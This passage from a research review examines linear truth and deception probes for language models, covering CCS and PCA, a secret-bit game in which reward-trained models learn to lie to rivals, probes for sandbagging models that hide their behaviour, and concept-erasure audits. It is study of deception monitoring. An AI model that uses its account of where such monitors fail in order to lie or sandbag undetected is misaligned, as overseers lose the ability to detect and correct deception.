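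But consistency isn't redundant. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the full stop after the answer, PCA scored only 51% to 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored at least 92%. The differences between versions contained truth, but they varied more along another direction. They therefore propose keeping only the last term of the identity and finding the direction that maximises $-2E[XY]$. A standard eigenvalue calculation finds this direction without depending on random starting weights. This method matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable.

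The new method can still choose a distractor. In the banana example, $-2E[XY]$ is 2 for the truth coordinate and 8 for the product. But the calculation also ranks further directions, and truth would come second.

This seems to have happened on COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, without anyone adding a distractor. In one question, the choice is whether a host serving dinner more likely led to the guests going hungry or being gracious. The two options often differ in sentiment, and the top direction followed that difference. It predicted the correct answer with only 53% accuracy, while the second direction reached 70%. Two directions stood out from the rest in the ranking, so a researcher could have seen a warning sign without labels. But the ranking doesn't identify which direction is truth, and even a single dominant direction could be a distractor.

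### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distractor before training the probe. They average the activations of the "Yes" and "No" versions of each pair, then cluster these averages. Within each cluster, they normalize the "Yes" and "No" activations separately by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

In the banana example, the average of each pair is $(0,d,0,0)$, so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, $d$ is always 1 and the product $2ad$ is simply $2a$, another copy of the token. Subtracting the cluster's means removes it:

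$$(1,1,q,2)\to(0,0,q,0),\qquad(-1,1,-q,-2)\to(0,0,-q,0).$$

Only truth is left. The same happens in the "Shed" cluster.

On film reviews with random words added, this gave large improvements for Mistral-7B. The test data had ordinary normalisation, so the probe itself had to ignore the random words.

| Method | Ordinary normalisation | Within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% |

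Logistic regression with labels reached 94%, so a sizeable gap remained.

The same procedure could also erase truth. Laurito and colleagues cluster the averages because truth has opposite signs in the two versions and cancels out. But the correct answer $q$ is the same in both and doesn't cancel. If the activations represent a review's sentiment strongly enough, the clusters may separate positive reviews from negative ones. In the cluster of positive reviews, every "positive" version is then true and every "negative" version false, so truth coincides with the token and the normalisation subtracts both. The accuracies of 77% and 81% show that this didn't happen completely in their experiment, but it could explain part of the gap.

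Clustering also can't remove a distractor that combines truth with something other than the token. Suppose a model represents what Alice would believe, and she is right about everything except companies. Her belief is $tc$, where $c$ is −1 for companies and +1 otherwise. Within the company cluster this equals $-t$, which averages to zero for both tokens if the data are balanced, so the normalisation doesn't remove it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future label-free methods, because a simulated person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own.

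### Newer tests

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, offer a way to check a CCS probe, not to improve it. Their method, polarity-aware CCS, matches a harmful statement, such as a stereotype, with a safe one that contradicts it, and completes both with "Yes" and "No". One of its two measures, the contradiction index, is

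$$p_{\text{safe}}^{+}\,p_{\text{harm}}^{+}+p_{\text{safe}}^{-}\,p_{\text{harm}}^{-}.$$

This measure is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If $p^-=1-p^+$ for each statement, acceptance probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 give a score of 0.77, while 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20. The other measure, polar consistency, compares the probability of accepting the safe statement with the probability of rejecting the harmful one.

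Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models whose representations had separated safe from harmful statements coherently, so their probes probably weren't just detecting an extra word. The test can expose an incoherent probe, but it can't establish that a coherent one tracks truth, because a probe that detects whether an answer endorses the more socially acceptable statement could also have a contradiction index of zero.

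In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models. In one experiment, they added a distractor to one of two solutions to a maths problem, regardless of which was correct. The distractor was a character's agreement, extra punctuation or a change of tense. Performance fell most for the distractors that were most prominent in the activations, and the character's agreement was the most prominent.

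They also used real political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt was about leaning and badly when it was about accuracy, because they found the leaning in both cases. On comments from news sites, the methods tended to find toxicity regardless of the prompt. For all of these CCS and PCA probes, normalisation had removed the mean difference between the two answer tokens.

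Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. In one task, probes had to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. At 99%, after subtracting the group means, truth has about 4% of the variance it would have in balanced data, so a balanced distractor only a fifth as large as truth would be equally prominent. A third challenge mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, where a good method should give the opinions intermediate scores. The confidence loss discourages this because it rewards extreme probabilities on every pair.

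No method was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining several label-free probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes made up for the losses, but only in part.

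## Is it better to change the training data than to erase the signal?

For a supervised truth probe, changing the training data is usually better than erasing the signal if the researcher can get labelled examples where truth and the cue disagree. Without such examples, truth and the cue have the same labels, and editing the activations doesn't determine which one the probe learns. Erasure has an advantage when labels for the cue are plentiful but labels for truth are scarce.

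### A game in which two labels coincide

Jayabahu's secret-bit game isolates the problem. The system prompt states a bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Some of the models learned to deceive rivals through reward training, and others were instructed to.

The probe reads the activation just before the model answers. It predicts the bit, not whether an answer is true, so the bit corresponds to the correct answer $q$ in the yes/no example. Jayabahu gives each trial three main labels. "Truth" is the secret bit. "Action" is the answer the game prescribes, which is the bit for an ally and its opposite for a rival. "Token" is the symbol that expresses this answer. In the plain version of the game, the model answers with the digit itself, so token and action are always the same.

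Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. The truth and action labels are equal in all of them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, which means that two candidate labels agree on all the training data, so the researcher can't tell from the data which one the probe has learned. Adding more ally conversations doesn't help, because a truth probe and an action probe would get the same scores on them.

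The two labels are opposites on rival trials. Take any two rival trials with different bits. If the probe gives the higher score to the trial with bit 1, the ranking is right for truth and wrong for action, and if it gives the higher score to the other trial, the reverse holds. Counting ties as one half,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{action}}=1 .$$

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds whatever the probe has learned. If a truth probe fitted on ally trials scores 0.006 on rival trials, the same probe scores 0.994 on those trials as an action probe.

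The 0.006 was the actual average for Gemma-2-9B over three rounds of reward training, after which the model lied to rivals every time. A probe that Jayabahu fitted on ally and rival trials together, using the secret bit as the label, ranked the same rival trials perfectly, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that reward training taught the model to hide the truth. The table gives AUROCs for truth at the final layer, each computed on about 150 rival trials.

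| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

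The last two models went wrong in training. They answered allies truthfully but gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes still ranked the rival trials mostly by truth. This suggests that the probes partly follow the answer the model is about to give, rather than the answer the game prescribes. These models' upcoming answer to a rival was a constant, which can't reverse a ranking. Jayabahu leaves the question open because the records don't directly compare the two answers.

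### Why erasing the token doesn't settle it

Jayabahu tested whether the ally-fitted probe just detects the output token, which the final layer encodes along a known direction. This meant projecting out the direction that separates the two answer digits and refitting the probe. For the reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC on rival trials stayed at 0.000. For a Llama model instructed to deceive, the AUROC went from 0.998 to 0.997.

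Jayabahu calls this a limited control, and it is a weak form of erasure. After Jayabahu deleted a truth probe's own direction from the Gemma activations, a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly. At layer 24, a new probe scored 0.997 even after INLP had removed eight directions.

But stronger erasure wouldn't have resolved the ambiguity either. In the plain game, the token on ally trials is the true bit, so LEACE fitted on those trials would erase both, as it does whenever truth and the cue are completely correlated. Weaker erasure leaves some of that signal, and the refitted probe then learns from labels that still match both the truth and the action.

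Random answer codes separate the token from its meaning. In this version of the game, each prompt gives a new code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, and the model replies with a letter. A given answer corresponds to the alphabetically first letter in about half the trials, so the letter is almost uncorrelated with the answer's meaning (the correlations in the data were between −0.05 and −0.01). All the results in the table come from this version. At the final layer of the Mistral model, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial predicted the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975, and another probe predicted the bit perfectly.

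With random codes, a researcher could erase the letter without harming the truth signal. But the probe fitted on ally trials would still be ambiguous between truth and the planned answer, which can be present as a meaning ("the value is 0") before the model turns it into a letter. Truth and action differ only on rival trials, so both the probe and an eraser for action would need those trials to separate the two.

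### Negated statements and "quirky" models

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain in *Truth is Universal* (2024) why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They find two directions that separate true statements from false ones, one that works for all statements and another whose sign flips when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, and adding negated statements to the training data lets it separate them.

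A short calculation shows when such a mixture fails. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the relevant part of the activation is

$$h=t\,g+t\,p\,v,$$

where $g$ is the general direction and $v$ the polarity-dependent one. On affirmative statements $h=t(g+v)$, so a difference-in-means probe points along $g+v$. Its score for a negated statement is

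$$t\,(g+v)\cdot(g-v)=t\,\big(\|g\|^2-\|v\|^2\big).$$

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if $g$ is longer than $v$, and backwards if $v$ is longer. This fits the reversed rankings of negated statements that Poulis and colleagues saw at early layers.

The secret-bit game has the same structure if $t$ stands for the bit, $p$ for the user's role, and $v$ for the direction of the upcoming answer. A model presumably represents its upcoming answer more strongly in later layers, so an ally-fitted probe should read truth at earlier layers and invert later. As expected, in every model whose probe inverted, the ally-fitted probe had scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. In one run of the reward-trained Gemma model, its score had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 by layer 27.

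This raises the possibility of changing the layer instead of the data. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, a model trained on addition problems learned to accept sums in Bob's prompts when the first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

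Mallen and colleagues point out that the training labels don't distinguish the correct answer from what the model will output. The probes' outputs still tended to match the correct answer in middle layers, but were less predictable in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, judging only by held-out examples of the kind it was trained on.

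With this rule, the best method closed 89% of the AUROC gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and a probe trained and tested on Alice's. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method closed 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. A final-layer probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts closed 98%. Choosing an early layer is therefore a useful fallback for someone who has no labelled examples of untruthful answers, but labelled examples work better. The rule also depends on the chosen layer representing truth more strongly than the upcoming answer, which can't be confirmed from the training data.

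### What the better probe does and doesn't show

In Jayabahu's main comparison, adding rival trials made the labels distinguishable but also doubled the training set, from about 350 examples to 700. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so the gain may not be due to the labels alone. Size probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, because more ally trials would have had the same ambiguity. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained truth probes on over 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* and also found that the diversity of training data mattered more than its volume.

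A more serious limit, mentioned earlier, is that the prompt states the bit, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tried a harder version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. On an instructed Gemma model, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying. But the model lied on only 55% of rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about the inferred bit failed.

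The inferred bit also had a second alias. The rule in the prompt could be "more than" or "fewer than". When Jayabahu used only "more than" in training, the bit always matched whether the first quantity was larger. A probe fitted on that data scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule was reversed. The training data included both allies and rivals, which fixed one ambiguity but not this one.

A well-identified probe also did not carry over reliably between tasks. Jayabahu took the probes fitted on allies and rivals in the stated-bit game and applied them unchanged to the inferred bit. On the reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a probe fitted on the new task reached 1.000.

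Jayabahu also steered the instructed Gemma model along each probe's direction at layer 32 and measured the share of truthful answers on rival trials where the bit was 1. That share ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction fitted on both kinds of trial. At layers 8 and 16, where the two directions were almost identical, they had similar effects.

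This fits the idea that the ally-fitted direction is partly the direction of the upcoming answer, but doesn't prove it. Pushing every trial the same way favours one value of the bit, and a direction that represents truth could do that too. The two directions differed most at layer 40, but neither had much effect there. The experiments do show that steering along the better truth probe's direction can change behaviour less, so steering strength is a poor way to choose between probes.

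### Training on true answers that break the rules

Von Klinski and colleagues studied more realistic conversations with larger models. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answer questions while playing 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each false answer has a true counterpart that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. The full dataset contains 8,916 answers.

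In this form, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. To remove that shortcut, they placed both answers after the persona's prompt, which makes the true answer out of character, improbable and contrary to instructions. They also built three small tests, with 200 to 400 answers each, in which truth is anti-correlated with one specific cue. Two are the likelihood and compliance tests described earlier. In the third, the persona-belief test, the prompt might say that a character called Nora privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may disagree with her. The probe has to rank "42" above "13".

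They evaluated eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, with the new probe in the last row.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
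| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Similar pairs, fitted without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
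| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and eight of the nine rows are below chance on compliance. The exception, the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", scores 0.196 on the persona answers with separate prompts, so its direction is mostly reversed. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored only 0.032 on compliance, despite having 129,776 training examples.

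The new probe's training data combines the factual statements in chat format, including negated ones, with what von Klinski and colleagues call forced-opposite questions. For example, a prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest even though it breaks the instruction, and "No" counts as a lie. The models give more than 99% of the probability to the false answer that follows the instruction, so the true answer in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely.

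An ablation suggests that the conflict examples caused the improvement. It kept the same two topics as the earlier chat-format probe and added forced-opposite questions. AUROC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance and from 0.885 to 0.975 on answers under the same persona prompt. The compliance result is unsurprising because the training data directly penalise using compliance as a cue. The training data contain no personas, so the persona result is stronger evidence.

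The training data didn't have to remove the correlation between truth and compliance completely. The three formats (affirmative statements, negated statements and forced-opposite questions) have equal weight. If a false statement counts as disobeying a request to state a fact, truth and compliance agree in two-thirds of the examples, which leaves a correlation of about 0.33. The one-third of examples where they disagree were evidently enough to make a truth-tracking probe the better linear solution.

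A probe could also pass reversed tests by penalising compliance, just as a probe trained after LEACE can over-correct for the answer token. A control experiment by von Klinski and colleagues makes that unlikely. They placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer is also the compliant and probable one. The new probe scored 0.978 in this test and 0.976 with the cues reversed. Reversing the cues lowered the score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" from 0.991 to 0.328.

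On the Gemma models, the new probe scored at least 0.900 on average for the persona answers, but it did much worse on some characters. When Gemma 3 27B played a wizard from the Harry Potter books, the AUROC with both answers under the wizard's prompt was 0.693. A probe can also pass tests for known cues and still fail. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three cue tests but 0.171 on answers under the same persona prompt. Something other than the three cues must have caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues expect more such cues, some of which could affect their own probe.

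### Conflict examples force a choice of label

Examples in which truth and compliance disagree help only if the researcher knows which to count as correct. In one dataset, Ying and colleagues made the opposite choice from von Klinski and colleagues. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie because it violates what the user expects.

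In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or logical truth, worked well on the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on this inverted dataset and on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

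Ying and colleagues treat this as evidence for a truth direction that holds across domains. But their labels require the joint probe to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary contexts and below them in the inverted one, so it can't be measuring factual truth in both. It may be closer to a probe for whether the model is misleading the user. That is a reasonable target, but it differs from the one von Klinski and colleagues chose, and a probe can't satisfy both definitions when the model is instructed to lie. Adding diverse training data therefore defines what a probe measures only as clearly as the labels do.

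### Removing the evidence from the text

A third option is to filter the cue out of the text before the probe can use it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) applies this to probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias, where the system prompt or the model's written reasoning often reveals the behaviour. Filtering out these revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

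The same study trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. Probes scored 0.51 on the sandbagging models, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. For bias, they scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. The models differed as well as the text, so missing evidence may not explain the whole drop. Still, a score of 0.51 means the probe detected almost nothing once the text no longer revealed the behaviour.

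Filtering doesn't require estimating a direction, and a word that the model never processes can't leave a nonlinear trace in its activations. But filtering can remove only cues that occupy separate pieces of text. It can't take the answer token out of an activation that exists to represent the answer, and deleting part of a prompt may change what the model does. If the filter only stops the probe from reading certain positions, activations at later positions can still carry information copied from the skipped ones.

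### What each approach costs

Even when the labels disagree only rarely, a researcher may not need to collect new data. Reweighting the existing examples can also remove the correlation. Suppose truth and the cue are each balanced and have correlation $\rho$. Give every example in which they agree the weight $1/(1+\rho)$, and every example in which they disagree the weight $1/(1-\rho)$. The weighted data have no correlation between truth and the cue, but the larger weights make the estimates noisier. By a standard approximation, $n$ weighted examples are worth about

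$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,(1-\rho^2)$$

balanced ones. At 80% agreement, $\rho=0.6$ and the data lose 36% of their value. At 99% agreement, 10,000 examples are worth about 400. At complete agreement, the second weight is infinite and there is nothing to give it to.

The same factor, $1-\rho^2$, limits a linear probe after LEACE. More data can make up for the noise from reweighting, but LEACE's loss remains even with unlimited data. In the noisy 80/20 example from earlier, a probe trained on reweighted data would have an AUROC of 0.921 whichever answers are usually true in the new data. After LEACE, the AUROC depended on the mix in the new data, because of the conditional leakage that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes.

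TC-LEACE does equally well in that example, but a researcher with the labels it requires can usually reweight the training data instead, without editing the activations.

The necessary disagreements can be hard to get. Many deception probes learn from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. Jayabahu works out how often "the prompt asked for a lie" agrees with "the model lied" when the two prompts are equally common:

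$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

where each $d$ is the share of lies under that instruction. An obedient model never lies under the first and always lies under the second, so $\gamma=1$ and the labels are perfectly aliased. Two of the models in the game behaved like this. Llama-3.1-8B lied 12% and 69% of the time, which gives $\gamma=0.785$. To get 25 disagreements, a researcher needs about 120 trials at that rate, but 2,500 at $\gamma=0.99$. The more reliably a model follows instructions, the less its natural behaviour helps to separate the two labels.

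A monitor for deception that nobody has yet caught would have no labelled examples to learn from. The forced-opposite questions may partly solve this problem, because the researcher writes both answers and labels them from known facts. Their success on personas suggests that results from artificial conflicts can carry over to some real ones, but they may not, since Jayabahu found that transfer from stated to inferred bits failed.

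The number of cues is a problem for both approaches. Ten yes/no cues have 1,024 combinations, and an activation can also encode products of cues, as probes for exclusive-ors have shown. Researchers can balance training data only for cues they have thought of. Erasure has a similar limit, because an eraser needs a label for the cue, or at least a way to find it automatically.

Erasure can avoid the need for truth labels. Suppose the activation before the answer is $h=b\,g+e\,v$, where $b$ is the true bit and $e$ is the answer the model is about to give, both coded as ±1. A researcher collects conversations in which the model lies about half the time, without knowing which answers are lies. Across this sample, $b$ and $e$ are uncorrelated. The researcher can observe $e$ from the model's output and fit LEACE to it, which removes $e\,v$ and leaves $b\,g$. A truth probe trained on labelled ally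 conversations with this edit applied could then learn only from the true bit.

Jayabahu didn't try this, and it has two weaknesses. If the model lies in only 1% of the sample, $b$ and $e$ have a correlation of 0.98, and LEACE removes nearly all of the truth signal along with the answer. With thousands of dimensions and a limited sample, the estimated direction would also be imprecise. But erasure could use information here that a supervised probe can't use directly.

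A fair comparison of the approaches would use the same activations, number of labelled examples and test data. Jayabahu's results come close because they include both a projection and a change of training data, but the two were tested in different games. The projection removed a single output direction in the plain game, while the change of training data was tested in the game with random codes. Von Klinski and colleagues compared only training sets. Ying and colleagues used INLP and LEACE to map different truth directions, not to protect a probe from a cue.

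Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined both approaches in the image classifiers described earlier, and their result favours erasure. They balanced the training photographs so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, but the classifiers still amplified the link between labels and gender, so the researchers turned to adversarial training. That result doesn't apply directly to truth probes. The classifiers were learning what to represent, and balanced labels didn't prevent them from representing gender. A truth probe works on activations that already exist, and these can contain the answer token as long as the probe gives it no weight.

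## How should erasure be tested, and when does leftover leakage matter?

A full test of erasure measures both whether the edited activations still contain the answer token and whether the token changes the truth probe's score. These results can differ because the probe's score can be unaffected by a trace that an attacker easily finds, or can change with the token even when a standard attack fails.

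### An audit in seven steps

Looking for the token in the edited activations takes several steps, because any single test can miss it or give a false alarm.

| Step | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Train a new attacker after erasure | The encoder defeated its adversary without removing the token |
| 2. Use linear and nonlinear attackers | The token remains in a nonlinear form |
| 3. Fit the eraser and test the attacker on different data | The erasure works only on the examples used to fit it |
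| 4. Attack true and false answers separately | Leakage within the two groups disappears in the overall score |
| 5. Compare with erasing random directions | The truth probe got worse only because part of the activation is missing |
| 6. Give the attacker a control task | The attacker has memorised the answers to the questions |
| 7. Score one unchanged truth probe in every condition | A difference between conditions comes from refitting the probe |

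In Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments, new attackers found signals that the adversaries had missed, which shows why the first step is necessary. The next two steps matter even for LEACE, which comes with a proof. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* compares three classifiers trained to predict an attribute that LEACE had erased from embeddings of face images. A linear probe trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new images, a linear attacker scored 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, and a neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903. The 0.5 score follows from how LEACE works, so it isn't evidence about new data.

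He and colleagues split their data by person, so no one's face appeared in both the training and test images. They also fitted the eraser on one set of people and trained the attackers on another. Researchers using truth probes should likewise keep all versions of a question in the same split, including both halves of a contrast pair.

Choosing the attacker can introduce another error. For each split of the radiographs, He and colleagues used validation data to choose between logistic regression and a neural network. They had too few images of tubes without collapsed lungs to compare the attackers within each diagnosis, so they chose by overall performance, which sometimes selected the weaker attacker. For the BiomedCLIP embeddings, the chosen attackers scored 0.648 among patients with the same diagnosis, but the neural network alone scored 0.731. Reporting every attacker's score is safer.

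### Comparing the attack with what truth alone reveals

When truth and the token are correlated, a common shortcut is to compare the attack with a guess based only on truth. If $\beta$ is the share of "Yes" answers that are true minus the share of "No" answers that are true, the best such guess has

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12|\beta| .$$

In the 80/20 example, that is 0.8. An attacker that scores higher must be using something in the activations besides truth. But a lower score doesn't rule out leakage, because erasure can make true and false answers harder to tell apart while leaving the token detectable within each group.

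This happened with the radiographs. The diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the attacker scored only 0.804 overall, which looks safe, but the attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The overall score also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, at 0.857, although the two erasers leave about the same conditional leakage.

A small group of test examples can produce a score above 0.5 by luck. For a fixed attacker tested on $n_1$ "Yes" and $n_0$ "No" answers, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is approximately

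$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}} .$$

With 200 examples of each class, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.03, so 0.55 is weak evidence of leakage. Retraining the attacker adds more variation. He and colleagues therefore used shuffled labels to estimate how far an attack's AUROC could differ from 0.5 by chance. To count a result as leakage, they required a conditional AUROC above 0.523 on the faces and above 0.578 on the radiographs, where some combinations were rare.

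### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack is evidence only about the attackers tried. *LEACE* defines guardedness only against a specified class of classifiers, so its definition has the same limitation.

An experiment usually shows even less than the definition requires, because training may not find the best classifier in the class, as happened with Akbari and colleagues' neural networks. Even many failed attacks don't establish an upper bound on the information that remains.

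LEACE's theorem fills this gap for linear attackers on the data used to fit the eraser. For nonlinear attackers, a researcher can make a failure more informative by planting a weak trace of known strength in a copy of the activations. If the attackers can't find the planted trace, their failure on the original activations is weak evidence of erasure.

### Damage from erasing random directions

Features in a language model share directions, so deleting any part of an activation can harm a truth probe. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to erase linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. It introduced a control that deletes the same number of directions at random.

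Without erasure, accuracy was 94.1%. Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, meant deleting 264 directions and reduced accuracy to 61.9%, while deleting 264 random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Erasing grammatical dependencies meant deleting 738 directions and reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy from erasing dependencies could therefore have come from deleting so many directions.

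In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with INLP and LEACE. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

| Erased property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
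| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the first two rows, the random control did more damage than INLP, but that comparison isn't very informative. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and the controls used 779 and 765 directions, so the first deleted everything and the second almost everything. INLP's directions must have overlapped enough to leave more of the activation intact. LEACE needed at most 45 directions and did more damage than its control every time.

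For the answer token, the random control has the opposite weakness: it could make even an unimportant feature look important. LEACE deletes one direction out of 4,096, and a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so deleting a random one does almost nothing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this problem in its own control, where the random directions contained much less of the activation than the directions under study. A fairer control would delete random directions with about as much variance as the answer token's direction.

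One random draw of directions isn't enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a representation and measured how well a model could still judge whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, accuracy could match that of the full representation or fall far below it, depending on which were drawn.

Elazar and colleagues' second check restores the erased label and measures how much performance recovers. In the 80/20 example, LEACE turns $t$ into $t-0.6a$. A probe that receives $a$ as an extra input can add $0.6a$ and recover $t$ exactly, so the loss came entirely from removing the token. By contrast, when INLP deleted both coordinates of $(t,\,t+a)$, restoring $a$ couldn't recover any information about truth. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments, restoring the labels and retraining the output layer brought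 accuracy to about 97% for all three properties after LEACE, but only to 87% for dependencies after INLP.

### Control tasks for the attacker

An attacker may succeed by memorising facts about its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a fixed random tag, which a probe can learn only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

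| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

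An attacker looking for the answer token could memorise the correct answer $q$ to each question and multiply it by $t$. A suitable control gives each question a random value $r$, either +1 or −1, and trains the attacker to predict $tr$. If the attacker does equally well on $tr$ and $tq$, memorised questions can explain its success, and there may be no other trace of the token. The control is useful only if the same questions appear in training and testing, because memorised answers don't help with new questions.

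*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to current models. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The equivalent control in an erasure audit would shuffle the "Yes" and "No" labels among answers with the same truth value and prompt format.

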